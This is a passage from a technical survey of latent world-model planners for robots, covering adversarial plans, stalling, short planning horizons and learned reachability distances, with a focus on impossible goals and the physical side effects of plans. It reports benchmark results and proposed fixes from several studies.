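*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives a Push-T example in which CEM reduced the latent cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's actions. By then, the plan's largest action was 2.32 times as large as the expert's largest. The paper doesn't report whether this plan failed, so the example shows that the search moved away from demonstrated behavior, but not necessarily that it found an adversarial plan.

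Their planner, LEAP, keeps LeWM's encoder and predictor and adds a second measure of success. A small decoder network D turns a predicted embedding into physical quantities such as positions. The cost is

E(a) = ‖ẑ_H − g‖² + 10 × (mean squared error between D(ẑ) and y)

where y holds the same quantities for the goal, and the second term averages over the last two predicted states. Neither term can be negative, so a plan can have a low total only if both are low. Using two states also makes it less attractive to pass through the goal for a single moment, as the tossed mug did.

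LEAP solved 94.8 percent of trials on average over Push-T, Cube, Reacher and TwoRoom, compared with 77.5 percent for LeWM with CEM. Most of this gain comes from starting with a learned guess at the right actions and improving it by following the gradient of the cost, rather than from the decoder. In a separate comparison with 50 trials per task, these two changes alone raised success from 77 to 91 percent, and adding the decoder raised it to 96.5 percent. With the decoder term as the only cost, success was 52 percent.

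The second measure helps when the embedding distance is a poor guide to physical distance. It offers less protection against a wrong prediction, since the decoder's input is the same predicted embedding. If the model wrongly predicts that the cube will reach the goal, the decoder's output will probably also place it there. LEAP rejects plans only if no candidate has a finite cost, which an impossible goal would not normally cause.

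### Training on the planner's own mistakes

The checks described so far leave the world model unchanged, but Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) retrain it in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They study planners that improve a single plan by following the gradient of the predicted cost through the network. On 50 PointMaze problems with DINO-WM, the predicted distance to the goal fell during planning while the true distance did not. CEM showed practically no such gap. This agrees with the adversarial rate of zero that Tian and colleagues found for CEM on PointMaze, but their other results show that CEM does not always avoid the problem.

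Agrawal and colleagues tried two kinds of retraining. In the online version, they ran the planner, executed its plans in the simulator, and trained the model on what really happened. In the adversarial version, they changed each recorded embedding z and action a slightly, in the direction that most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to predict the recorded next embedding z′ anyway:

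minimize over the model f: the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

where the maximum is over small changes δ_z and δ_a.

| Success with replanning (%) | PointMaze | Wall | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planning, original model | 68 | 80 | 76 |
| Gradient planning, online training | 88 | 80 | 76 |
| Gradient planning, adversarial training | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| CEM, original model | 92 | 82 | 92 |

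Training on the planner's own failures helped surprisingly little. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main problem. Adversarial training made the cost vary more smoothly with the actions, which removed many of the poor plans where gradient search gets stuck. Online training left the cost about as uneven as before and also needs a simulator.

In the online version, every start and goal came from an expert's trajectory, so the model never learned from attempts to reach impossible goals. Such attempts would be easy to add in simulation and might teach the predictor that plans of this kind fall short, but the weak results on feasible goals are a reason for caution.

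### The checks with an impossible goal

None of these studies gave its planner an impossible goal, so it is untested whether a round-trip penalty would make a planner stop. The formula suggests that the penalty would need to be larger in that case. With a feasible goal, the model usually gives a working plan a low cost too, so a moderate penalty on the adversarial plan is enough to rank it below the working one.

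In the example with a true cost of 1, the best adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.24, while an accurately predicted plan has a cost of at least 1. The gap is at least 0.76, or 3.8 standard deviations. If β is 1, the planner chooses the accurately predicted plan only if the adversarial plan's mismatch is at least 3.8 standard deviations higher.

Even a perfect check would not make the planner reject an unreachable goal. It would remove the adversarial plans, and the planner would then choose the nearest state it can really reach, whatever the side effects. But the chosen plan's predicted final distance to the goal would be close to the true one, so a limit on that distance would be more useful than it is now.

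### What an adversarial plan does physically

In Tian and colleagues' Wall example, the predicted final state is at the goal, but the simulated agent ends on the wrong side of the wall. In another case, which uses MPPI, the path never goes through the door. On Cube, the arm drops the cube far from its target. Jia and colleagues show a Metaworld plan that leaves a door half open, although the model predicted that the door would open fully.

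Nothing breaks in these simulations, and the cost function has no term for contact forces. A real arm following a plan that passes through a wall would press against the wall until its motors or a separate safety filter stopped it. An arm that drops a cube can pick it up again, which may not be possible with a glass because it may break.

The sooner a planner takes a new image, the less of such a plan it executes. LeWM executes its whole plan before taking a new image, while V-JEPA 2-AC executes only one short movement. New images help with feasible goals. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner given only the first image, which then used its own predictions, succeeded in 36 percent of episodes with a thirty-step rollout. Replanning from real images raised this to 52 percent.

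When the goal is impossible, the planner can get the robot's position from a new image, but it can't detect that its last plan failed, because the standard loop doesn't compare the predicted state with the observed one or keep a record of failed plans. If the robot has driven into a wall and the scene looks the same as before, the next search starts from nearly the same embedding, with the same errors in the model. It may well produce the same plan again, and the robot would keep driving at the wall until it ran out of steps.

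## Why short-horizon planners stall, and whether stalling protects

A robot that drives at a wall until its steps run out has stalled because its model is wrong. A planner with an exactly correct model and a feasible goal can also stall if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Stalling might seem useful when the goal is impossible, since a planner that gets stuck early won't get as far as stacking a mug on a laptop.

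### A planner that never moves

*Aim Short to Reach Far* proves that perfect prediction and perfect search don't prevent stalling, using an example small enough to check by hand. Every state is a point (s, s²) on a parabola, and the goal is (2, 4), where s = 2. Each action moves the agent forward along the curve by raising s by anything from 0 to 1/8, so a block of five actions adds at most 5/8. The embedding is simply the pair of coordinates, and the squared distance to the goal is

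D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

At s = −1 the agent stands at (−1, 1), and D is 9 + 9 = 18. The longest possible block takes it to s = −3/8. Its first coordinate is then closer to 2, but its second has dropped from 1 to 0.14, further from 4, and D has risen to about 20.5. Every shorter move also ends above 18, so the best five-action plan is to do nothing. The agent is in the same state at the next decision and finds the same plan, so it never moves. The same happens from every start between s = −1.5 and s = −1.

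The goal is still feasible, since 24 full-sized actions lead there from s = −1. The same planner reaches it if it aims in turn at a series of nearer points on the curve, at s = −7/8, −1/4, 3/8, 1, 13/8 and 2. It can reach each point from the previous one within one block, so it can always reduce the distance to its current target to zero.

If the agent can also move backward, it slides away from the goal to s ≈ −1.71, where D has a false minimum of about 14.9, and stops there.

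A longer horizon would help in both versions. From s = −1, a plan needs eleven actions to end in a state that scores below 18. From the false minimum, it needs nineteen to score better than staying.

### How far ahead the distance is useful

The parabola is an extreme case. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* measures the same limit on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. The test sets a later frame from an expert's demonstration as the target, then compares the expert's next five steps with 100 random five-step sequences. The plannable range is the largest tested distance to the target at which, on average, at most 10 random sequences score better than the expert's.

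With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. The expert needs 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters was more accurate but didn't extend the range. In a separate test on recordings of a real robot, V-JEPA 2-AC's score favored the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead, but was close to chance at ten steps. Those recordings differ from its training data, which may explain part of the drop.

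A further experiment used the simulator in place of the learned predictor, and the planner scored each plan by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. Success still fell from 92 percent with targets five steps ahead to 41 percent at twenty steps. The learned model reached 40 percent at twenty steps, so prediction errors can't have been the main problem at that distance. The arm's dominance of the image can't explain the drop either, because the score didn't use images.

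Latent distance also stops indicating which direction leads to the goal when the goal is far away. Sakib and colleagues took pairs of frames neighboring each of a set of recorded frames, with one frame in each pair closer to the goal, and checked how often the closer frame also had the smaller latent distance. They measured true distance to the goal in hops through their graph of recorded frames, where a hop is either five recorded steps or a jump between two very similar frames.

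One hop from the goal, LeWM's distance ranked the two frames correctly almost every time. Six hops away, its accuracy was still 0.74 on Push-T but only 0.50 to 0.59 on the navigation tasks, where guessing would give 0.5. At twelve hops on a medium-sized maze it was 0.44, so the ranking was wrong slightly more often than right. Accuracy fell at about the same rate with raw pixels and four other encoders, and training LeWM for longer hardly helped. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the problem is comparing two whole images when walls separate the places they show.

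A planner that follows such a distance may stall or wander. If every short plan seems to lead away from the goal, as on the parabola, it stays put. If the distance is nearly flat, small differences between candidate plans determine where it goes. In closed-loop runs on the medium maze, only 48 percent of LeWM's decisions brought the agent closer to the goal. On average, an agent that started 34 hops away was 28 hops away after 15 decisions.

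### Stalling and wandering in the benchmarks

*Aim Short to Reach Far* also counts how often LeWM planners stall when the goal is 100 to 150 steps away. A failed run counts as a stall if the coordinates that matter for the task stayed within a quarter of their success thresholds over the last ten decisions. The table gives the success rate on 128 goals per task, followed by the share of failures that were stalls. The nearby targets in the last column are frames from recorded episodes.

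| | Plans of 5 actions | Plans of 25 actions | Plans of 5 actions, nearby targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 7.0%, 119 of 119 | 15.6%, 43 of 108 | 46.9%, 59 of 68 |
| Push-T | 2.3%, 100 of 125 | 7.0%, 34 of 119 | 69.5%, 36 of 39 |
| TwoRoom | 1.6%, 42 of 126 | 17.2%, 0 of 106 | 46.9%, 13 of 68 |
| Reacher | 25.8%, 0 of 95 | 66.4%, 0 of 43 | 75.8%, 0 of 31 |

On Push-T, the results fit the parabola well. With five-action plans aimed at the final goal, 100 of 125 failures were stalls. With nearby targets, all 89 successful runs took a detour, in which the physical error rose at least half a success threshold above its previous low. A planner that looks only five actions ahead and measures the distance to the final goal tends to reject such detours.

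No failed run on Reacher was a stall, and on TwoRoom two thirds of the failed agents were still moving at the end. LeWM's standard 25-action planner failed on Push-T almost as often as the five-action planner but stalled in fewer than a third of its failures. The two planners differ in their search settings, so horizon length may not be the only cause. Still, the comparison suggests that a longer plan can get an agent moving without getting it to the goal. The Cube figures are based only on the cube's position, so the arm may have kept moving in runs that count as stalls.

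Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that wandering agents on TwoRoom often move away from the goal. Singh used a reproduction of LeWM to encode images of many positions, then compared the latent distances between positions with the true distances. Latent distance averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.7 for those 100 to 120 units apart, but only 19.9 for those more than 150 units apart. Beyond about 120 units, moving away from the goal can therefore lower the planner's cost. LeWM's original weights have the same flaw.

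With goals 100 steps away, 37 of Singh's 50 runs failed, and 26 of those ended farther from the goal than they had started. The median failed run ended at 1.41 times its original distance from the goal. A learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal avoided nearly all of these failures. All the goals were feasible. Moving the wrong way is harmless in TwoRoom, where nothing can break, but a real robot arm that did so over a table could cause damage.

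### Objective traps and misranked actions

A planner can stall because of its latent distance or its model. In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) separated the two causes in planners that push a block to a pose shown in an image. These planners improve each plan by gradient descent and start each new search from the unexecuted part of the previous plan. In 12 of the 15 settings tested, at least 96 percent of failures were stalls in which the block stayed in place. The high rates occurred even with familiar shapes and clean images, so unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation.

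Lee and colleagues stopped the simulator at 101 stalls in which the pusher barely moved either. At each one they scored 51 simple plans, each a single straight movement followed by holding still. They computed every score twice, once from the model's prediction and once from the images that the simulator produced when it executed the plan. They then sorted the stalls into two groups:

- In an objective trap, no simple plan lowers the real cost by at least 5 percent compared with staying put. A perfect model would make the planner stay too, at least among these plans.
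- With misranked actions, some simple plan would lower the real cost, but the model gives staying a better score.

For the familiar T-shaped block, 45 percent of the stalls were objective traps and the rest came from misranked actions. None came from the search failing to find a plan that the model scored well.

The model was often wrong even about an unchanged scene. In 98 percent of the stalls with the T-shaped block, it underestimated the cost of staying put. It overestimated the cost of the best simple plan by a median of 92 percent. Predicted progress per executed chunk of five actions was at least 0.03, while actual progress was zero. The planner typically moved the pusher out and back, so the next search began from the same state and nearly the same plan.

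Switching the search method to CEM, which draws new random plans each time, got the pusher moving, but in 90 to 99 percent of failures the planner still stalled without moving the block.

In a medium-sized maze, the model predicted the cost of staying in place almost exactly, with a median error of 1 percent. Yet the agent stood idle in roughly half of the failures under two of the three kinds of dynamics. At least 93 percent of these idle cases were objective traps, where simple plans brought the agent closer to the goal but none lowered the latent cost.

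Objective traps matter most for impossible goals. When the goal is infeasible, the nearest reachable state is an objective trap by definition, because no plan lowers the real cost any further. An agent in a dead end of the maze is also in an objective trap, even though its goal is feasible. In both cases staying has the lowest cost and some distance remains, so the planner can't distinguish an infeasible goal from a dead end.

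### The swapped-goal test

A stall would be even weaker evidence about the goal if the planner's scores hardly depended on that goal. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested this dependence by scoring plans against the wrong goal. They executed 64 candidates from the last round of a small CEM search in the simulator. They then ranked the real outcomes twice, first by latent distance to the correct goal image and then by latent distance to the previous episode's goal image.

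To judge a ranking, they compare its first choice with the best candidate available. Let J be a candidate's true distance from the correct goal. The normalized regret is

NR = Σ (J of first choice − J of best candidate) / Σ (mean J − J of best candidate)

where both sums run over the episodes. NR is 0 if the ranking always puts the best candidate first and 1 if its first choice is no better than a random one. The table gives the results for JEPA-WM.

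| Normalized regret | Correct goal | Previous episode's goal |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Wall | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Push-T | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Meta-World | 0.83 | 0.91 |

On the first three tasks, the score depends on the goal, since with the wrong goal image it does no better than a random pick. On the Meta-World task, where an arm has to reach past a wall, the choice of goal image made little difference. This was also the only task where none of the planner's candidates reached the goal within the horizon, which would always happen with an impossible goal. However, this is one task and one model, and the task's goals may resemble each other more than those of the other tasks do.

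Zhang and Li also tried the wrong goal on other sets of candidates, such as those from the first round of the search and recorded actions. There, ranking by the wrong goal still did better than chance, with a regret of 0.38 to 0.87, so part of the ranking doesn't depend on the particular goal. Some plans presumably end in places that are closer to most goals, and a planner would favor them even if its own goal were impossible.

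### Stalling as an accidental safeguard

A planner that stalls early may do little harm when given an impossible goal, because the most drastic ways of reducing the remaining distance usually take many steps, and some of those steps increase it at first. To stack the mug, for example, a robot that has reached the pictured arm pose has to leave it again, which increases the distance. A planner that looks one or five actions ahead would reject that step, just as the agent on the parabola does. In the stalled runs on Push-T, both the pusher and the block had almost stopped moving.

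However, this protection is a side effect of short planning and doesn't depend on whether the goal is possible. Every goal in the stall counts above was feasible. The planner that stalled most solved only 9.2 percent of its tasks on average, so its users would have good reason to replace it. They also couldn't treat a stall as a sign that the goal is impossible, since abandoning every stalled goal would have meant abandoning hundreds of feasible ones.

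A stalled planner may still move a lot. Lee and colleagues define stalls by the block's movement, and their CEM planner kept moving the pusher without moving the block. When they recolored the block red, the encoder lost much of the information about its angle. Failed agents then rarely stood still, even though the planner had little information about how to turn the block. With a real arm, any of these useless movements could cause a collision.

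A short planning horizon does not protect against a harmful act that lowers the cost within that horizon. Sweeping an unexpected vase off the table or letting go of a cup in the wrong place may take only a single movement.

A short horizon can even cause harm that a longer one would avoid. Suppose a robot's hand has to move 12 cm to its pictured position and a glass stands halfway. The robot can move up to 13 cm at a time, but no single movement that avoids the glass brings the hand closer than 9 cm to its target. Let the cost be the squared distance in centimeters, plus 30 if the glass falls over:

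| Plan | Movements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 144 |
| Avoid the glass, stop 9 cm away | 1 | 81 |
| Go straight through the glass | 1 | 30 |
| Go around the glass | 2 | 0 |

A planner that looks one movement ahead knocks the glass over, while one that looks two movements ahead goes around it. If the goal photograph also shows a mug that no longer exists, every plan's cost rises by the same amount, so the choice doesn't change. The numbers are invented, but in general a short horizon rules out long plans, whether harmful or careful, and leaves only the harmful plan when the careful route is longer.

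None of the experiments on stalling measured damage, so it's unknown how often either effect would occur. The case for stalling as a safeguard is strongest when causing harm would take many steps, the latent distance to the goal would rise along the way, and a single movement can't reach anything fragile, as it could on a kitchen counter.

### Longer reach and fewer stalls

Researchers treat stalling as a defect and have found several ways to remove it. Anchored Planning, the method in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, gives the planner nearer targets. It searches recorded episodes for a segment whose first frame resembles the current image and whose last frame resembles the goal image, then aims at the frame five steps after the segment's start. On all four tasks, two rounds of CEM toward such a target solved more goals than thirty rounds toward the final goal.

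Anchored Planning reduced stalls on Push-T from 100, when the planner targeted the final goal, to 36. Those 36 stalls made up most of the 39 remaining failures. Given an impossible goal, the search would still return a recorded segment, because one is always the closest match. The planner would then start along a route that doesn't lead to the goal.

Graph Anchors achieves a similar effect by combining pieces of different episodes. On a large maze with goals 400 steps away, it raised LeWM's success rate from 8 to 87 percent. On the medium maze, a graph built from only 1 percent of the training episodes still gave a 63 percent success rate.

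*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second planner that works on a longer time scale. This upper planner searches over macro-actions, short vectors that each stand for a sequence of ordinary actions. A separate predictor estimates the embedding after each macro-action, and the first of these embeddings becomes the target for the ordinary planner. Because the upper planner scores only the end of the whole route, it can choose a first macro-action that leads away from the goal.

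The upper planner raised success rates on a real Franka arm. Given only the final goal image instead of three in sequence, V-JEPA 2-AC alone succeeded in none of 50 pick-and-place trials with a cup and none of 50 with a box. With the upper planner, it succeeded in 70 percent of trials with the cup and 60 percent with the box. Success on drawer tasks, some of which require the hand to move down before it moves sideways, rose from 30 to 70 percent.

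A planner can also predict further ahead. On sixteen Meta-World tasks, extending the rollout from five to thirty steps raised success from 30 to 47 percent with the same amount of computation. Keeping the five-step rollout but using frames five steps ahead in an expert's run as goals raised success to 76 percent.

| Success (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Anchors, large maze, 400 steps | 8 | 87 |
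| Upper planner, real arm, placing a cup | 0 | 70 |
| Upper planner, Push-T, 75 steps | 17 | 61 |
| Longer rollout, Meta-World | 30 | 47 |
| Expert's frames as targets, Meta-World | 30 | 76 |

None of these methods checks whether the goal is feasible. A longer rollout or an upper planner lets the system compare more end states, including any harmful ones that lie closer to the goal image. In the glass example this helps because it adds the careful route. When the goal is impossible, it may also add the stack of objects, which a short-horizon planner would never have evaluated.

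Two further methods target stalls directly by giving the planner a memory. Lee and colleagues store the prediction error after each executed chunk of actions and add it to later predictions for similar actions in similar states. If pushing against a wall changed nothing the first time, the corrected model no longer predicts that it will work. Together with extra training on the planner's own runs, this raised success with the T-shaped block from 53 to 79 percent. In the settings they examined most closely, the pusher was idle in 69 to 96 percent of failures without the memory and in 5 to 9 percent with it.

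Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering*, store the embeddings of states the agent has visited and make it costly to return to them. They define a latent trap as a region that doesn't contain the goal and that the planner's own choices never lead out of. Because an ordinary planner has no memory, its chance of escaping doesn't grow with the time it has been stuck. Their remedy changes the cost to

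C(a) + λ · c̄ · ρ(a)

where c̄ is the average cost of the candidates, ρ(a) runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the plan's predicted end comes closer to the stored states, and λ is the strength of the effect. Zhao and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with LeWM and with a hierarchical model. Success rose in all eight combinations, for example from 41 to 63 percent for LeWM in a maze of four rooms.

With an impossible goal, the area around the nearest reachable state also fits this definition of a trap, because the agent never leaves it and the goal isn't there. The penalty would therefore push the planner away from the best state it can reach. In the missing-shelf example with w = 20, posing the arm cost 1 and stacking the mug cost 1.96. If λ is 0.5 and c̄ is 4, the penalty can raise the cost of staying in that pose from 1 to as much as 3, which is more than the cost of stacking the mug. The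 planner would probably try other harmless arm positions first, but the penalty raises the cost of each one once the arm has been there. Nobody seems to have tested this method with an infeasible goal.

Graph Anchors comes closest to detecting an impossible goal. The goal might be a photograph of the puck on the table, taken before the robot swept the puck off. The links between consecutive frames of an episode run only forward in time, so if no episode shows the puck returning, the graph may contain no route to the goal. Sakib and colleagues' planner then reverts to the goal image itself.

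That choice is reasonable for their benchmarks, where every goal is feasible and a missing route only means a gap in the data. When they removed the links between similar frames of different episodes, success on the medium maze fell from 86 to 6 percent, although every goal was still reachable. The graph can also contain routes that don't exist. It represents the goal by the most similar recorded frame, and links between similar frames run both ways, so a frame that differs only in a small puck could create a false route.

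## Estimating whether a goal can be reached

A missing route in a graph of recorded frames doesn't prove that a goal is impossible. Another approach is to train a network to estimate how many steps it would take to reach a goal. A reliable estimate would let a planner recognize an impossible goal before moving anything.

### Why resemblance is not reachability

Suppose a door lets a robot pass from a corridor into a storeroom and then locks behind it. In state A the robot stands just outside the door, and in state B it stands just inside. Seen from above, the two states differ by a few pixels, so their embeddings are probably close. The robot can get from A to B in one step but can never get back.

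An embedding distance can't represent that a robot can travel from A to B but not back, because ‖E(A) − E(B)‖ and ‖E(B) − E(A)‖ are equal. Suppose the robot can go from the corridor into the storeroom but can't get out again. If it is in the storeroom and the goal photograph shows it in the corridor, the planner still computes a small distance, as if the robot had almost arrived.

The temporal distance d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps in which any policy can take the agent from s to g, and it is infinite if no policy can. Here d(A, B) = 1 and d(B, A) = ∞. Temporal distance is a quasimetric. It may differ between the two directions, but it satisfies

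- d(s, g) ≥ 0 and d(s, s) = 0
- d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) for every state w

The last condition is the triangle inequality, which holds because going through w is one way to get from s to g. It also implies that if a goal is unreachable from one state, it is unreachable from every state that can be reached from there. If the robot can walk from B to a shelf C in three steps, then ∞ = d(B, A) ≤ 3 + d(C, A), so d(C, A) must be infinite and the robot can't reach the corridor from the shelf either.

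The distance to an unreachable goal has to be infinite. If it were 100, the goal would look closer than a feasible goal 150 steps away. A finite value would also break the rule that d(s, g) equals one plus the smallest distance to g from any possible next state. If every state in the storeroom had a finite distance to the corridor, the state with the smallest distance would need a next state with an even smaller one, and there is none. Infinity satisfies the rule, since ∞ = 1 + ∞.

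A planner that used exact temporal distance as its cost would behave differently from the planners described so far. If the goal and the robot were both in the corridor, every plan that ended behind the locked door would have infinite cost, so the robot would stay out of the storeroom. If the goal was impossible from the start, every plan would have infinite cost, including the null action, so stacking a mug on a laptop would not lower the cost. Real planners have only a learned estimate of this distance.

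### Learning distances from recorded steps

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that the lowest possible costs of getting between states always form a quasimetric. Their method, quasimetric RL (QRL), uses a network whose architecture guarantees the triangle inequality. If each step costs 1, training solves

maximize the average of d(s, g) over pairs of states
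subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

They compare this to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains, where the shortest chain determines how far apart the objects can get. If the recordings contain a 7-step route and a 12-step route from s to g, the triangle inequality caps d(s, g) at 7, and the maximization pushes it up to 7.

In the door example, the recorded step from A to B caps d(A, B) at 1. No chain of recorded steps leads from B to A, so nothing caps d(B, A) and the maximization keeps raising it. In principle, this is the right way to treat an impossible goal.

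Wang and colleagues prove that QRL recovers the true distances if the network can represent any quasimetric and the data cover the states well enough. They also tested it on MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill and gravity makes the two directions very different. They divided the states into a 160 by 160 grid to compute the true distances. Of the methods they compared, only QRL recovered those distances accurately both for a single goal and for many goals.

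QRL assumes that an action always has the same result. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that keeps the triangle inequality even when results are random. They consider where the agent will be at a random future moment, with each further step γ times as likely to be chosen as the one before. Let p(g | s) be the probability that an agent starting in s is in g at that moment. The successor distance is

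d(s, g) = min over policies of log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ]

Contrastive learning can estimate these probabilities by training a network to distinguish randomly matched pairs of states from pairs in which one state follows the other in a recording.

If the agent reaches g after exactly H steps and can stay there, p(g | g) is 1 and p(g | s) is γ^H. The distance is then H × log(1/γ), or about 0.01 per step when γ is 0.99. If the agent can never reach g, p(g | s) is zero and the distance is infinite.

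However, the successor distance combines delay and the risk of failure in a single number. The distance is about 0.70 both for a goal that the agent will certainly reach in 70 steps and for a goal that it reaches in one step with probability one half and otherwise never reaches. A user deciding whether to let a robot attempt a goal would want to distinguish these two cases.

Temporal metric distillation combines a quasimetric structure with contrastive learning of temporal distances, according to Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*.

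Value-guided JEPA planning applies a similar idea to latent planners. *Predictive but Not Plannable* describes it as training the representation so that distances between embeddings approximate a goal-conditioned value function or a quasi-distance. The planner can still minimize an embedding distance, which now also reflects how long the goal takes to reach. But an ordinary symmetric distance would be the same in both directions through the one-way door.

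### A temporal cost for a frozen world model

In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced LeWM's cost and left its encoder, predictor and search unchanged. The new cost comes from a small network that estimates how many steps apart two embeddings are. They trained the network on 100,000 pairs of frames, each pair from a single recorded episode and labelled with the number of steps between its frames. During planning, the network estimates the steps from each plan's predicted final embedding to the goal's.

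They tested this cost on TwoRoom with distant goals, half of them across the wall. In one illustrated example, the start, goal, model and search budget were the same for both costs. The agent stopped near the wall with raw latent distance, but went through the doorway and reached the goal with the temporal cost. The table gives averages over three trained versions of each model, with 100 episodes per version.

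| TwoRoom, distant goals (%) | Success | Ended in wrong room | Stuck at wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, latent distance | 7.0 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| LeWM, temporal cost | 96.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| PLDM, latent distance | 32.7 | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| PLDM, temporal cost | 84.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, success fell to zero, so the gain depends on the timing information. Training also needs some pairs that are far apart. On another set of TwoRoom goals, a network trained on pairs from whole episodes reached 97.5 percent, while one trained only on pairs up to 50 steps apart reached 36.7 percent.

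It is less clear that the network learned much about walls. LeWM's embedding captures the agent's position almost perfectly, but the two directions that encode it account for less than 1 percent of the latent distance. When Li and colleagues planned for the same goals using the distance along only those two directions, success was 90.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the full latent distance. This two-direction distance contains no information about the doorway, so most of the gain seems to come from giving position enough weight. The world model presumably supplies the rest, since it predicts which plans the wall will block.

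The labels also ignore direction. Li and colleagues put the two frames of each pair in random order, so a step through a one-way door would teach the network that the way back also takes one step. TwoRoom has no one-way moves, so this problem doesn't appear in its results. A planner that relied on the network's estimates could walk into the storeroom as readily as one that used raw latent distance.

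### Asking whether a budget is enough

*Predictive but Not Plannable* trains a network R(z, z′, h) to estimate the probability that the agent can get from z to z′ within a budget of h steps. The training method, RC-aux, labels two frames that lie 12 steps apart in an episode "no" for a budget of 10 and "yes" for a budget of 15. Without such examples, the network could learn only to recognize frames from the same episode, regardless of the budget. Pairs from different episodes are always labeled "no". RC-aux also trains the world model to predict several steps ahead.

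The planner then uses the cost

C(a) × max(m, 1 − λR)

where C(a) is the usual latent distance, λ sets the strength of the effect and m is a small minimum. R is the highest reachability score along the predicted path, given the steps that remain at each point. With λ = 0.85, a plan with a latent cost of 10 has a final cost of 1.5 if R is 1 and 10 if R is 0.

The table compares RC-aux with LeWM after continued training without it. Each figure is an average over 250 episodes.

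| Success (%) | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, continued training | 88.8 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 52.8 | 72.8 |
| RC-aux | 98.0 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 |

The gain is largest on Wall, where a goal can be close in a straight line but only reachable by a long path. With λ set to zero, so that planning doesn't use the reachability score, the same training still raised success on Wall to 74.8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the better-trained world model.

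If the network detects that a goal is impossible, R is close to zero for every plan. The factor is then about 1 for all of them, which removes the discount, and the planner continues to rank plans by latent distance instead of stopping.

### Reachability without complete routes

QRL restricts distances only along steps that appear in the data. Yamada and colleagues extend these restrictions to motions that the agent could have made but that nobody recorded. Their method, ReQRL, fits a simple linear model to recorded steps and uses it to compute the set 𝓡(s) of all movements δ that the agent could complete from state s within a fixed number of steps. It then requires

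max over δ in 𝓡(s) of ⟨−∇d(s, g), δ⟩ = 1

where ∇d is the slope of the estimated distance as the state changes. The best available movement must therefore bring the agent one unit closer, with distance measured in units of that fixed number of steps. A separate condition applies near the edges of the region that the recordings cover. It discourages estimates in which the agent gets closer to the goal by moving out through a wall.

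Yamada and colleagues tested ReQRL on OGBench, a benchmark for goal-reaching from recorded data. The recordings in the table contain only short stretches of the routes the agent has to travel. EikHiQRL is the closer comparison because it trains its policy much as ReQRL does. It assumes that the agent can move equally fast in every direction. The collision rate is the share of steps in which the body touches a wall.

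| | QRL | EikHiQRL | ReQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, large maze: success (%) | 3 | 63 | 89 |
| Humanoid, large maze: collisions (%) | 18 | 13 | 6 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze: success (%) | 0 | 41 | 67 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze: collisions (%) | 16 | 7 | 4 |

The lower collision rates are encouraging, since most work on latent planners reports only success rates. But ReQRL trains a policy from body measurements and positions, rather than searching through a world model or comparing images.

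It is also unsuited to detecting impossible goals, because its main condition is that the agent can move closer to the goal from every interior state, which is false for an impossible goal. The paper's proofs assume that all distances are finite, and the learned distance to the corridor would also be finite.

### Why "never" is hard to learn

Many goal-conditioned methods learn a discounted value instead of a number of steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a goal 500 steps away has a value of about 0.007 (0.99^500) and an impossible goal has a value of 0, so a small error in the network's estimate hides the difference.

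The successor distance takes the logarithm, which separates the two values again but magnifies the error. If the network outputs 0.005 instead of 0 for an impossible goal, the logarithm turns this into a distance of about 527 steps, so the goal would look slow to reach but feasible.

Networks also output finite distances, even for unreachable goals. QRL's maximization would keep raising the distance to an unreachable state forever, but Wang and colleagues found that this enlarges the network's weights and slows training, so they weaken the maximization for distances that are already large. The value for an impossible goal then depends on when training stops and on what the network has learned about similar states. Their guarantee for approximate solutions depends on the average true distance, so it guarantees nothing if that average is infinite.

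A learned temporal cost is finite even when the goal is to put a mug on a shelf that is missing. The cost might be lower for a mug on a stack of objects than for a mug on the table, because the stacked mug looks more like states that came shortly before success in the recordings.

Recorded data alone can't determine whether a goal can be reached. If no episode shows a robot returning from the storeroom, the door may be locked or nobody may have tried it. The recordings fit both explanations, so a method that treats routes missing from the data as impossible will sometimes reject feasible goals.

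Li and colleagues show that a planner's success can depend heavily on having training data from a few crucial places. In a separate test on TwoRoom, they trained a network on true path lengths, which are better labels than elapsed time. When all the training positions were at least 95 pixels from the doorway, the planner never succeeded, even though half the training pairs lay on opposite sides of the wall. When half the positions were near the doorway, it succeeded in all 100 episodes. They ran this test on only one trained model.

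Hindsight relabeling, a common training technique, removes most examples of failure. It takes a state that the agent reached later in an episode and treats it as the original goal. This turns failed attempts into useful examples, but every relabeled goal is one that the agent reached. In the game with the sword and the shield, an agent that has picked up the sword would train only on goals in which it still has the sword. The network's training data would then include no unreachable goals.

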